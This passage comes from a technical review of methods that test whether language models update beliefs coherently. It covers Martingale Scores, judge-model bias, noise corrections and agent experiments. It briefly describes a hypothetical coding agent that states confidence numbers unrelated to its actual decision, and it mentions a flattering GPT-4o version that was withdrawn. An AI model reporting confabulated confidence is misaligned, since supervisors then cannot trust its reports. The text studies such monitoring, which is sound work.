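The prior-conforming prompt was partly a check on the method, since a measure of entrenchment should rise when a model is told to entrench its beliefs. It did rise in forecasting, where the average chain-of-thought score was 0.018 with the critical-thinking prompt, 0.031 with no prompt and 0.062 with the prior-conforming prompt. In paper review, the prior-conforming prompt told models to argue one side. This lowered the average from 0.086 to about zero, and two models had significantly negative scores. Either the prompt didn't entrench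 the models in paper review, or the score didn't detect it.

The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the scores may not hold today. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason by reinforcement learning, had a significantly lower tendency to entrench than the others. He and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. With no system prompt, it scored 0.070 on r/ChangeMyView, against 0.067 for a version from a week later. The score therefore did not set the flattering version apart, although the prompts differed somewhat.

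### From a positive slope to a fault

A positive slope isn't quite the same thing as entrenchment. A belief becomes entrenched when it moves further in the direction it already leans, so beliefs above 0.5 should rise and beliefs below 0.5 should fall. The slope alone does not show this, because it says nothing about where the line crosses zero. If the fitted line were

change in belief = −0.10 + 0.1 × belief,

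the score would be 0.1, yet every belief would fall. A belief of 0.9 would fall by 0.01, against its own lean.

A fault can also appear only in the intercept, β₀. A model that grows more confident by 0.05 at every step, whatever the question, has a slope of zero but an intercept of 0.05. The martingale property requires both to be zero, so anyone who uses the score should report both.

Pooling different questions can also produce a slope that comes from differences between groups of questions. A coherent reasoner would still pass, because changes that average zero on every question also average zero in the pool. But suppose a model starts half its questions at 0.7 and, on average, stays there. It starts the other half at 0.3 and drops to an average of 0.25 after some thought, perhaps because it takes into account that events of that kind rarely happen. The slope is then 0.05/0.4, or 0.125,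 which is higher than the average on r/ChangeMyView. This model has a predictable drift, since it should have started the second half at 0.25, but it has no general habit of reinforcing its own opinions. Fitting a separate slope and intercept for each type of question would help to distinguish such a drift from a general habit.

The 51 positive scores are also weaker evidence than 51 independent experiments would be, because the setups drew their questions from the same three sources and used the same judge model.

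### What the judge model measured

He and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assign a probability to every step, instead of asking the models themselves. They wanted the confidence that the text expresses, but they told the judge to give its own probability that the answer is "yes", "as an independent third-party observer", after reading each step. Their prompt also has a blank first entry for the judge's belief before it has read any of the reasoning. The resulting probabilities measure how the text changes GPT-4o's belief. They may resemble the confidence of the model that wrote the text, but GPT-4o can find an argument weak even if that model was certain of it.

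The judge also receives the whole text at once and fills in all the probabilities in a single reply. It is instructed to base each number only on the steps up to that point, but it has already seen how the text ends. If the ending influences its early numbers even slightly, a perfectly coherent model will appear entrenched.

For example, suppose a model's starting beliefs vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and its reasoning then raises or lowers each belief by 0.2 with equal probability, so the true slope of the change against the starting belief is zero. Now suppose the judge's reading of the start is shifted a tenth of the way towards the ending. The judge records a start that is 0.02 too high before every rise and 0.02 too low before every fall, and a change of 0.18 instead of 0.20. The covariance between the starting reading and the change is 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.0036,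 and the variance of the starting readings is 0.04 + 0.0004 = 0.0404. The slope is therefore 0.089, about as large as the scores that He and colleagues found. Nobody has measured whether GPT-4o's readings shifted in this way, but a shift this small would be enough to produce scores of that size.

Other kinds of judge error cannot explain the positive scores. If the judge overestimates the confidence expressed in one text by 0.1 at every step, the error cancels out of every change and only pulls the slope towards zero. Errors that are independent from step to step push the slope below zero, as Akke and colleagues show, so they would hide entrenchment.

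He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's readings with those of three other models and two people. They found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 and concluded that judge bias was highly unlikely to explain their results. But the two people did the same task as the judge models, so if seeing the ending affects early readings, it could have shifted everyone's in the same direction. A better check would show the judge each text one step at a time, in separate calls, so that later steps can't affect earlier readings.

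Even a perfect judge might mistake the structure of an argument for a change of mind. A model may have settled on "yes" before it writes anything, then open with background and build up to its conclusion. The text becomes more confident even though the model's belief hasn't changed. Asking the model for a number at every step would avoid this problem, but the number might not match what the model believes.

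An ideal Bayesian reasoner has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it knows, so more thinking would not change its beliefs without new evidence. But a reasoner with limited time may have good reason to change its mind as it works something out, and a change in its beliefs is suspicious only if the direction was predictable.

### Does entrenchment make forecasts worse?

He and colleagues support their interpretation by comparing Martingale Scores with accuracy. In forecasting, setups with a larger Martingale Score in absolute value tended to have a worse Brier score. Their fitted line for chain of thought puts the Brier score slightly below 0.25 when the Martingale Score is zero and above 0.25 when it is 0.04. Always answering 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so even the least entrenched models do only slightly better than that.

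The link can follow from simple arithmetic when models have this little skill. If a model knows nothing about a set of questions, half of which resolve "yes", a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². A forecast of 0.6 scores 0.26 on average, and one of 0.8 scores 0.34. A model that moves from 0.6 to 0.8 as it reasons will therefore have a positive Martingale Score and a worse Brier score. A skilled but underconfident forecaster would improve its Brier score by making the same change. The link found in these models may not hold for better forecasters, who have more reason to become confident.

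The paper is inconsistent about whether entrenchment goes with lower accuracy in paper review. The main text reports this correlation in both domains with known outcomes, forecasting and paper review, but the limitations section says the study does not demonstrate it for paper review, possibly because acceptance decisions are noisy. The evidence therefore comes from forecasting alone. He and colleagues also describe the link in domains with known outcomes as causal, but they compared setups that differed in model, prompt and method, and controlling for those differences does not rule out the arithmetic above as the explanation. Their appendix reports that reasoning moved beliefs slightly more towards the truth than away from it, so it helped a little on average even if the models entrenched.

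### Why repeated answers should not drift

Asking the same question repeatedly works without the judge model. This method began as a way to study in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without retraining. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models a series of observations and had them generate more, adding each generated value to the prompt before the model produced the next.

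A Bayesian predictor's probabilities should not drift in this process, because its own guesses give it no new evidence. Suppose it has seen three heads in five tosses of a coin and began by treating every possible bias as equally likely. Its probability of heads on the next toss is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 4/7. It now generates a toss from that probability and treats the result as real. After a generated head, its probability of heads rises to 5/8, and after a generated tail it falls to 4/8. The average is 4/7 × 5/8 + 3/7 × 4/8 = 4/7, the same as before. The probability can change within a single run, but its average over many runs must stay the same.

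Falck and colleagues illustrate why this could matter with a clinical trial in which a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients carries no information, but if the model's predictions drift as it goes, its estimate for a patient depends on whether it fills in that patient first or last. Falck and colleagues call this drift "introspective hallucinations" because the model has changed its predictions by querying itself.

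In this version of the test, the evidence comes from the model's own probabilities, so a failure can't be explained, as it could on other belief paths, by the reasoner being wrong about how often each kind of evidence turns up.

A language model can also fail this test without being incoherent. It assigns probabilities to whole sequences of text, so its belief about one fixed item, such as the tenth answer, automatically obeys the martingale property while it generates the first nine. But its probability of heads can drift from one position to the next. A model that has learned that people avoid long runs when they make up coin tosses might predict human text very well and still fail. The test therefore shows incoherence only if the model should treat every position alike.

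Falck and colleagues compared Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now superseded, with a Bayesian reference model. When the models saw 50 coin tosses and generated 25 more, most stayed within the reference range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when the models generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated on a task about symptoms and disease written in ordinary language. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian but acknowledged that their datasets were small and artificial.

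They were also wary of long runs. If a model has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. A failure over 100 steps may therefore come from one slip rather than a steady bias.

### Early drift, then stability

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applied the same idea to multiple-choice questions, where researchers can compute a model's exact probability for each option, A to E, instead of estimating it from samples. Researchers prompted the model to list 100 answers to one question, drawing each at random from its own probabilities. The paper calls this prompted predictive resampling.

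On a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers compare this to the warm-up period of a sampling algorithm. They shortened it by asking the question separately a few times and placing those answers at the start of the list. Five of these "seed answers" removed most of the drift.

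The paper infers that the model has a coherent belief that it fails to access at first. Stability alone is weak support for this, because a model that copies its earlier answers would also be stable. For example, a model could ignore the question and pick each new answer at random from the answers already on the list. After A, A, B, its probability of picking A is 2/3. With probability 2/3 it adds another A, which raises the probability to 3/4, and otherwise it adds a B, which lowers it to 2/4. The average is still 2/3. This model satisfies the martingale property perfectly from its second answer onwards, even though it has no information about the correct answer.

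The accuracy figures are also evidence against the idea that repetition uncovers a better belief. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA and two other tests. Each cell shows accuracy followed by calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once | 61.2%, 0.246 | 80.5%, 0.125 | 78.0%, 0.107 |
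| Repeated, no seed answers | 46.0%, 0.176 | 62.6%, 0.162 | 50.0%, 0.127 |
| Repeated, five seed answers | 61.2%, 0.128 | 80.7%, 0.126 | 78.0%, 0.197 |
| Trained for coherence, five seed answers | 62.2%, 0.157 | 80.5%, 0.085 | 77.0%, 0.067 |

Without seed answers, the repeated lists were 15 to 28 percentage points less accurate than a single ordinary answer. With five seed answers, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level, as expected if the model were continuing the list it was shown. Each test used only 100 to 200 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the loss without seed answers is far too large to be chance.

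OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, showed the same early drift. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also had it write complete solutions to maths and science problems repeatedly. They converted the solutions to numerical representations and found that the average representation shifted at first and then settled.

### Training a model towards coherent beliefs

The last row of the table comes from a model that the researchers trained to drift less. Their method, the self-consistency loss, needs no correct answers. It compares q₁, the model's average probabilities a few answers ahead, with q₂, its average probabilities further ahead (at most six answers). Training holds q₂ fixed during each update and minimises the cross-entropy of q₁ relative to q₂, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the two are equal. This moves the earlier probabilities towards the later ones.

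As intended, it sharply reduced drift in both Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B on all three tests. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the remaining violation of the martingale property is at most proportional to the square root of the remaining mismatch.

Training had a mixed effect on calibration. The trained Llama model with five seed answers had a lower calibration error than asking once on every test, but some of that improvement came from the seed answers. When the untrained model also had five seed answers, the trained model's error was lower on AI2-ARC and CommonsenseQA but higher on TinyMMLU. The largest improvement was on CommonsenseQA, which also supplied the training questions. The paper reports the trained model's accuracy only with seed answers, which restore accuracy even without training, so we can't tell from the table how training alone affects accuracy.

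On TinyMMLU, the version of OLMo 3 7B that drifted the most had the lowest calibration error, 0.094. This was the untrained version without seed answers, and it was also the least accurate, at 44%. The paper cautions that the martingale property is only a necessary condition for Bayesian inference, and that reducing violations makes a model internally consistent but does not ensure that it is well calibrated. It also says that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

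A model that gave the same probabilities to every question would have just as low a loss, since its early and late answers would always match. The Martingale Score, which He and colleagues suggest using as a training objective too, has the same weakness, because a model that never changes its probabilities has a slope of zero. They propose checking whether the Brier score improves at the same time, which would catch such a model but requires questions with known outcomes.

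A safer approach is to train on what a coherent reasoner would do with the evidence. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues studied models that recommend flights to a user with hidden preferences. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. One copy of Gemma 2 9B had trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and another on the user's actual choices.

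The copy taught by the Bayesian assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the copy trained on the right answers did so 69% of the time. The original model's agreement was close to the one in three expected by chance. A likely reason the imperfect teacher worked better than the right answers is that in early rounds the user's choice depends on preferences nobody could yet have inferred, whereas the Bayesian assistant's recommendation depends only on evidence the model has also seen. The comparison favours the first copy, though, because it measures agreement with that copy's own teacher.

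When the first copy got a recommendation wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. For the second copy, the figures were 48% and 26%. Both copies made more mistakes when the ideal assistant was unsure, especially the first. The order of the evidence should not matter, and both copies passed a rough check of this, since shuffling the earlier rounds did not significantly change their agreement with the ideal assistant.

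*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and compares four versions of the reward. The first rewards accurate reports of belief, the second rewards the best decision given the correct belief, and the third alternates between the two. The fourth rewards accurate reports together with decisions that agree with them. The fourth needs the accuracy requirement because a model rewarded only for agreement could choose an action first and then report whatever belief would justify it.

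## Language-model agents that receive new data

An agent that runs experiments or reads the news gets new evidence as it works, so its beliefs should change, and a supervisor wants to know whether they change by the right amount. Akke and colleagues studied five models that planned experiments in chemistry and biology, and found that all five overreacted to the results. They first had to correct the excess-movement test and the Martingale Score, because random error in the readings of an agent's beliefs makes even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact on both.

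### Agents that choose experiments

In one task, the agent looked for the conditions that gave a chemical reaction its best yield. It could choose among 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, which made 1,728 combinations. Chemists had already tried every one, so "running" an experiment meant looking up its result. In each of ten rounds, the agent picked five combinations and saw their yields before picking again.

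Seven datasets of this kind covered reactions, proteins, self-assembling peptides, solar-cell materials and metal catalysts. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model worked with three levels of background information in the prompt. The first level gave real chemical names and properties. The second kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1". The third removed all the chemistry, and the agent chose among arbitrary words for cars, trees and animals.

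The metal catalysts were mixtures in varying proportions, which made beliefs about them too hard to read. That left six datasets. Five models, three levels of background and 15 repeats gave 1,350 campaigns and 13,484 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers).

A judge model, GPT-5-mini, read each trace and estimated how likely the agent thought each option was to be part of the best combination. Its estimates for the 12 ligands, for example, would add up to 100%. The best combination never changes, so the successive estimates form a proper belief path. The martingale property holds even though the agent chooses its own experiments, because each choice depends only on what the agent already knows.

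Akke and colleagues derived a second set of beliefs from the agent's choices. They added one to the number of times an option appeared in a batch, then divided by the batch size plus the number of options. If there are 12 possible ligands and four of the five experiments in a batch use the same one, the agent's "action belief" in that ligand is 5/17, or 29%. Even if all five use it, the figure is only 35%.

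The two sets of beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 and led to the same verdict. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the judge could often see the agent's final choices in the trace. The judge did not simply copy those choices, since in 35% of batches the agent left out an option that the judge had rated highest. But an agent's choices don't exactly reflect its beliefs. If it sensibly tests one ligand after another, its action beliefs will change a lot even if its opinion of the ligands hardly changes.

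The accuracy of the judge's readings is also hard to establish. Akke and colleagues compared them with the full experimental results, counting an option as good if it ranked in the top third. The Brier score was about 0.30 and the calibration error about 0.29, which they interpret as clear overconfidence by the models or the judge. However, beliefs about 20 amino acids must add up to 1, so they average 0.05, while a third of the amino acids count as good. Someone with no knowledge who gave each amino acid 0.05 would have a Brier score of 0.30 and a calibration error of 0.28. Since most of the options in the six datasets are amino acids, these scores are weak evidence of overconfidence.

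### What the first update can show

After the correction for noise, excess movement was positive and the Martingale Score was negative at every step and at every level of background information. Both results point to overreaction. Beliefs also moved about three times as much after the first batch of results as after later ones. Akke and colleagues take this to mean that the first data largely overwrote the models' earlier beliefs. But large early movement is not necessarily excess movement, because a coherent reasoner's beliefs may also move most at the start, when there is most to learn.

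The campaigns with arbitrary words raise another doubt about the first step. For a question with several options, the excess movement of one step simplifies to

2 × the sum over options of (present belief) × (present belief − next belief).

If the agent starts with equal belief in all n options, the excess at the first step is zero whatever the agent believes next, because each present belief is 1/n and the changes across options add up to zero. An agent asked to choose among meaningless words should start this way, but the excess was positive at the first step too. Either the models favoured some words before they had any data, or the readings were wrong.

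The readings can go wrong if the judge confuses the options an agent wants to test with those it thinks are best. Suppose an agent has no preference among 12 options and picks five to try, and the judge gives each of the five 20%. If the judge's later readings are correct, they will average 1/12 for each option, and the first step will have an average excess of 2 × (0.20 − 0.083) = 0.23. The agent would appear to overreact strongly even though it made no mistake.

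### Readout noise adds up

Readout noise is error in measuring a belief, as opposed to change in the belief itself. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same agent may give a probability of 60% one time and 65% the next from the same evidence. A judge model adds its own errors.

As with the tournament forecasters, independent errors with variance s² add 2s² to the average excess movement of each step. The whole increase comes from added movement, because the errors lower the measured uncertainty equally at the start and end of the step.

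Noise may hardly matter on a short path. Augenblick and Rabin found that it had only small effects in simulations with 20 steps. But noise adds to movement at every step, while uncertainty reduction can never exceed 0.25. With s = 0.05 and beliefs in the middle of the range, noise adds 0.005 per step, or 0.1 over 20 reports and 1.0 over 200. For a coherent agent that starts at 0.5 and ends up certain, normalised excess movement would be about 1.4 with 20 noisy reports and about 5 with 200.

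Asking the agent for its beliefs more often makes the problem worse, since each report then reflects less new evidence but just as much noise. Movement equals uncertainty reduction at any reporting frequency only if the readings are exact.

The Z test is even more sensitive, because it ignores the size of the changes. If a belief stays at 0.5 and the errors are normally distributed, the average excess per step is 2s² and its standard deviation is about 3.5s². The s² cancels, so Z is about 0.58 × √n after n steps. It reaches 1.96 after about 12 steps, however small the noise. Augenblick and Rabin's minimum total movement of 3 only delays the false alarm. With s = 0.05, total movement reaches 3 after 600 steps, when Z is about 14.

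Noise pushes the Martingale Score below zero because it affects both sides of the regression. A reading that is too high makes the starting belief look higher and the next change look lower. If V is the variance of the true beliefs in the data, a coherent agent's measured slope is approximately

−s² / (V + s²).

For beliefs with a standard deviation of 0.2 and s = 0.05, this bias is −0.06, about as large in magnitude as the positive chain-of-thought scores that He and colleagues found. Unlike the added movement, it does not grow with the length of the path.

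Akke and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 found the bias in the two published methods during a search for bugs. Its proposed fix did not fully remove the bias.

### Two corrections and what they remove

Both of the corrections they settled on use the reading before the present one. Let b₀, b₁ and b₂ be three readings in a row. The change from b₁ to b₂ contains the errors in those two readings, but not the error in b₀. The corrected Martingale Score is therefore

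covariance of (b₂ − b₁) with b₀, divided by covariance of b₁ with b₀.

Statisticians call b₀ an instrument, a variable related to the true belief but not to the error in measuring it. For a coherent agent, the numerator is zero because nothing known at the time of b₀ can predict a later change in its belief.

The correction to excess movement estimates the noise and subtracts it. The error in b₁ raises the first change, b₁ − b₀, and lowers the second, b₂ − b₁, by the same amount. It therefore contributes −s² to the average product of the two changes. A coherent agent's true changes are uncorrelated, so multiplying the average product by −2 gives an estimate of 2s². Subtracting this estimate from the excess movement of the second step gives, for a yes-or-no question,

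(2b₁ − 1)(b₁ − b₂) + 2(b₂ − b₁)(b₁ − b₀)

= (b₁ − b₂)(2b₁ − 1 − 2b₁ + 2b₀)

= (2b₀ − 1)(b₁ − b₂).

The corrected statistic is the ordinary excess movement, computed with the previous belief instead of the current one. It is another case of the general equation for Bayesian reasoners.

Akke and colleagues checked both corrections on an artificial agent that had to find a hidden combination in a game similar to Mastermind. After each experiment, the agent learned roughly how many parts of its guess were right. It calculated its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, and the researchers then added as much noise as they had estimated in the language models' data. Over 300 campaigns, the uncorrected excess movement averaged 0.0241 per step, close to the theoretical value of 0.0250. After the correction, it was −0.0013, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Martingale Score went from −0.035 to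 0.002.

This test checked for false alarms, using a rational agent and independent noise. The corrections can also remove real faults, which the test could not show. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5, reads a result that justifies a belief of 0.6, jumps to 0.7, and returns to 0.6 at the next report. The excess movement is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The correction is 2 × (−0.1) × 0.2 = −0.04, so the corrected excess is zero. An overreaction that the agent reverses at the next report looks the same as a bad reading, so the correction removes both.

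The overreaction that Akke and colleagues still found must therefore have lasted longer than one report, unless errors that lasted equally long caused it. Their corrections assume that errors do not carry over from one reading to the next. If half of each error does carry over, noise adds s² to each step's excess before the correction and s²/2 after it. Errors could carry over if the judge misreads a phrase that the agent keeps using for a few rounds.

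The first step is again the hardest to interpret because there is no earlier reading to compare it with. The correction has to assume the first reading is about as noisy as later ones. But an agent with no results yet may express its views more vaguely, which would make them harder to read.

Entrenchment can also weaken the correction. When an agent's true changes tend to continue in the same direction, the product of successive true changes is positive and offsets the noise, so the noise estimate is too low. (Akke and colleagues set the estimate to zero if it is negative.) The correction then leaves some noise in the result, which can hide the shortfall in movement that entrenchment would otherwise produce.

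A supervisor who can question the agent directly can do better by taking two independent readings at each step, from separate copies of the agent with identical context. The supervisor then multiplies the belief from one copy by the change from the other. Independent errors cancel on average, without an earlier reading. In the example above, the calculation still gives 0.04, so the brief overreaction remains visible. This method doubles the number of queries and doesn't remove errors that the two copies share, such as those caused by a misleading question.

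### Two meanings of entrenchment

Akke and colleagues conclude that the belief paths rule out entrenchment, which He and colleagues found when models reasoned without new data. The papers describe entrenchment differently, although both use the same sign of the Martingale Score to detect it. He and colleagues use the term for a belief moving further in the direction it already leans. Akke and colleagues describe that finding as beliefs drifting back towards the prior.

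An agent can drift back towards its prior and still be classified as overreacting. Suppose its belief starts at 0.6, drops to 0.3 after a bad result, and then the agent gradually reasons its way back to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Its movement is 0.12 and its uncertainty ends where it began, so its excess movement is also 0.12, which stays positive after the noise correction. A supervisor could test for this fault specifically by multiplying each change in belief by the first belief minus the belief just before the change. The product averages zero for a coherent agent and is positive for one that keeps returning to its first belief.

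Averages can hide entrenchment as well. On the reaction described earlier, GPT-5.4 chose X-Phos, the most widely cited ligand for that class of reaction, in 63% of its selections when it saw the real names, but in only 12% when it saw arbitrary words. The best ligand, the much less famous CgMe-PPh, made up 6% of its selections with real names and 49% with arbitrary words. The model could evidently learn from the results which ligand was best, but its prior knowledge interfered. A belief that stays high round after round adds almost nothing to either test.

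The papers' findings may differ partly because they measured beliefs differently. The judge in He et al. saw a whole argument before rating its beginning, which can make a coherent model look entrenched. The judge in Akke et al. rated a separate trace for each round, where errors tend to look like overreaction. The arrival of new data is also a plausible reason for the difference, but neither paper varied it while keeping the measurement method fixed.

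Akke and colleagues ran an experiment on why the agents depend so heavily on recent data. The models tended to pick combinations close to ones already listed in the prompt. Instructing them to consider the whole range of options did not significantly change how widely they explored. Removing the list of past results, while still letting the agents use those results through a statistical tool, did change it significantly. The effect on performance was unclear, so the study does not establish that overreaction made the agents worse at finding good combinations. Even an agent with coherent beliefs could do poorly if it chose uninformative experiments.

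### Reactions to news

Other research suggests that language models react too little to news. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) introduces EvolveCast, a benchmark built from 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. A model gives a probability when the question opens and another after seeing a later headline. The benchmark compares this change with the change in human forecasts on the platform Metaculus, so it needs a crowd forecast for every question but can be used before the outcome is known.

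They tested six small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and called their updates "heavily underresponsive". The published measures don't establish this. As Jhang (2026) also points out in *Hearsay or Fact?*, the measures show how far the models' changes were from the crowd's, but not which were larger. Also, the crowd had seen everything published since the question opened, whereas the model had seen one headline, so a coherent model should often have moved less.

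The models agreed with the crowd on the direction of change (up, down or none) at most 35% of the time. This may be partly because they answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show small revisions, while any movement by the crowd counted as a change. When the researchers instead asked whether a headline should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time.

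Giving the models all the headlines since the question opened did not help, and often made the larger models worse. When asked only for the direction, one model with 7 billion parameters wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where the crowd had not moved if it saw all the headlines, compared with 221 if it saw only one. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a paper on how additional news can make forecasts less accurate, includes a prompt that warns models that news coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen.

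A supervisor can test for this upward drift without a crowd forecast or a known outcome by checking whether an agent's forecasts rise on average each time it searches for news. The test has to include searches that found nothing, because a coherent forecaster might raise its estimate whenever it finds a story and lower it slightly whenever it doesn't. Leaving out the empty searches would make that forecaster look biased.

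### Hearsay and the format of the question

Jhang measured how far a single sentence moves a model's stated probability, and how much this depends on wording. The test used pairs of statements in which the first makes the second plausible. Each pair came with one sentence that should raise the probability of the second statement and one that should lower it. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. The method needs people to label the direction of the change but not its correct size, so Jhang makes no claim about whether the models moved too much or too little.

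In all fifteen setups, which included recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that", instead of presenting it as something the model had learned, reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the setups. Some reduction is reasonable for hearsay, but in many of the setups this wording also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often.

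All fifteen setups also gave fewer answers at the very ends of the scale when Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number. This affects the belief-path tests because a coherent reasoner that reports 100% can never revise that belief. If an agent rounds 97% up to 100% and later drops to 70%, the excess movement is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the unrounded belief. A supervisor who changes the question's wording or format partway through a task will also create movement unrelated to the evidence.

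Jhang's data cannot show whether the models' beliefs have the martingale property. The experimenter supplied one sentence in each direction for every pair, regardless of how likely a reasoner would be to encounter either, so the two resulting beliefs don't have to average to the original one.

### Weak signals in a series of numbers

Augenblick and colleagues found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence. Akke and colleagues say that language models do the same in card-drawing tasks, citing *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026). That paper contains no card-drawing task, but one of its experiments is relevant to whether language models overreact to weak evidence.

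Bini and colleagues showed models a chart of 40 numbers and asked them to forecast the next two, then revealed one more number and asked again, for five rounds. Each number equalled a fraction ρ of the previous one plus random noise, so the latest number helps predict the next one a great deal when ρ is close to 1 and not at all when ρ is 0. They worked out which value of ρ each model's forecasts implied and compared it with the true value, so this method requires knowing the true ρ.

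Three smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) overestimated ρ, especially when it was low, so they overreacted most when the latest number was least informative. Three larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimated ρ almost correctly when forecasting one period ahead but overestimated it when forecasting five periods ahead. All six models are now old, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

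The same forecasts would allow a test that doesn't require knowing ρ, because the models forecast some numbers twice. Suppose the true ρ is 0, the model behaves as if it were 0.3, and the 40th number is 20. The model forecasts 0.3 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8 for the 42nd number. The 41st number averages zero, so the model's revised forecast after receiving it also averages zero. The average revision is therefore −1.8, and its direction is predictable from the first forecast.

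### Tracking a user's changing opinions

An assistant that talks with the same user many times may also have to keep track of what that user believes. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 2,400 simulated users, each with 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values or products. After each session, a model estimated the user's position on several scales. In some sessions the user had encountered new evidence, and in others the model only had an opportunity to nudge the user.

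Myakala and colleagues tested seven models, all now superseded. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o was best at following changes caused by evidence, scoring 0.83 out of 1, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74. Claude resisted drift better, scoring 0.81 to GPT-4o's 0.61. They conclude that models that adapt well to a user also drift more.

Their drift score doesn't support this well. It compares the directions in which the model's estimate and the user's actual position change, and gives a lower score when the two agree. If the user's position doesn't change, the formula gives a perfect score however far the model's estimate moves. If the position shifts slightly, a model that correctly follows it scores lower.

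Most of the benchmark relies on human judgement, either to label the user's position after every session or to rate the model's replies. One of its four measures needs no labels or ratings and subtracts the share of no-evidence sessions in which the model's estimate changed noticeably from the share of evidence sessions in which it did. Claude scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42. A supervisor could calculate the same difference for a working agent by comparing steps that returned new information with steps that returned nothing, using only a log of what the agent saw.

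The belief-path tests don't apply directly to these estimates, because a user's opinion today and their opinion next month are different quantities. An assistant may have good reason to expect a user to grow more sceptical over time, in which case its estimates should drift. The tests are valid only if the question stays fixed, for example if the assistant is asked after every session how likely the user is to support a particular policy at the end of the year.

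## Stated beliefs compared with actions and internal states

An agent's stated belief is confabulated if it does not reflect what drives the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent means to mislead. A coding agent might settle on a patch at its first step and then report confidence levels of 50%, 60%, 45% and 80% as it works, only because numbers like these usually accompany careful work.

Tests on a single belief path can miss this. Suppose the agent ignores its evidence and moves its stated belief up or down by 0.1 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 1. This path has the martingale property and the right amount of movement on average, but it has nothing to do with the patch. To detect the problem, a supervisor needs to measure the same belief in another way, such as from the agent's decisions or the computation inside the model. The agent's choice of experiments can also serve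 as evidence of its belief, though that choice depends on what the agent is trying to learn as well.

### Decisions that contain more than the report

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that models stated with the medical decisions they made. It tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks about heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. Each model was given facts about a patient and stated the probability of a condition. In a separate conversation, so that the stated probability could not influence the decision, the model chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

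They set two conditions for a report to count as a belief that guides decisions. First, the report must be sufficient, meaning that it includes all the information about the outcome that the model uses in its decision. For example, if a model gives many patients the same 30% chance of heart disease, but those it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than those it doesn't, its decisions used information that its report left out. Second, the report must be action-guiding, meaning that as the stated probability rises, the model must shift towards actions that are more worthwhile if the patient is ill.

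Neither condition requires knowing how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues prove that a report meets both if and only if some nearly rational decision maker could hold the reported belief and behave exactly as the model does. But testing for sufficiency requires the true diagnoses, so a supervisor cannot do it while they are still unknown.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. To measure how much the reports left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted each diagnosis from the report alone, then from the report and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 5% for both GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. DeepSeek-R1's average comes almost entirely from heart disease, where the reduction was 22%. The reduction was clearly above zero in only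 eight of the 16 combinations, so the evidence that reports omit information is less consistent than the first test suggests. Only Llama 4 Scout, on the fever task, clearly violated the second condition.

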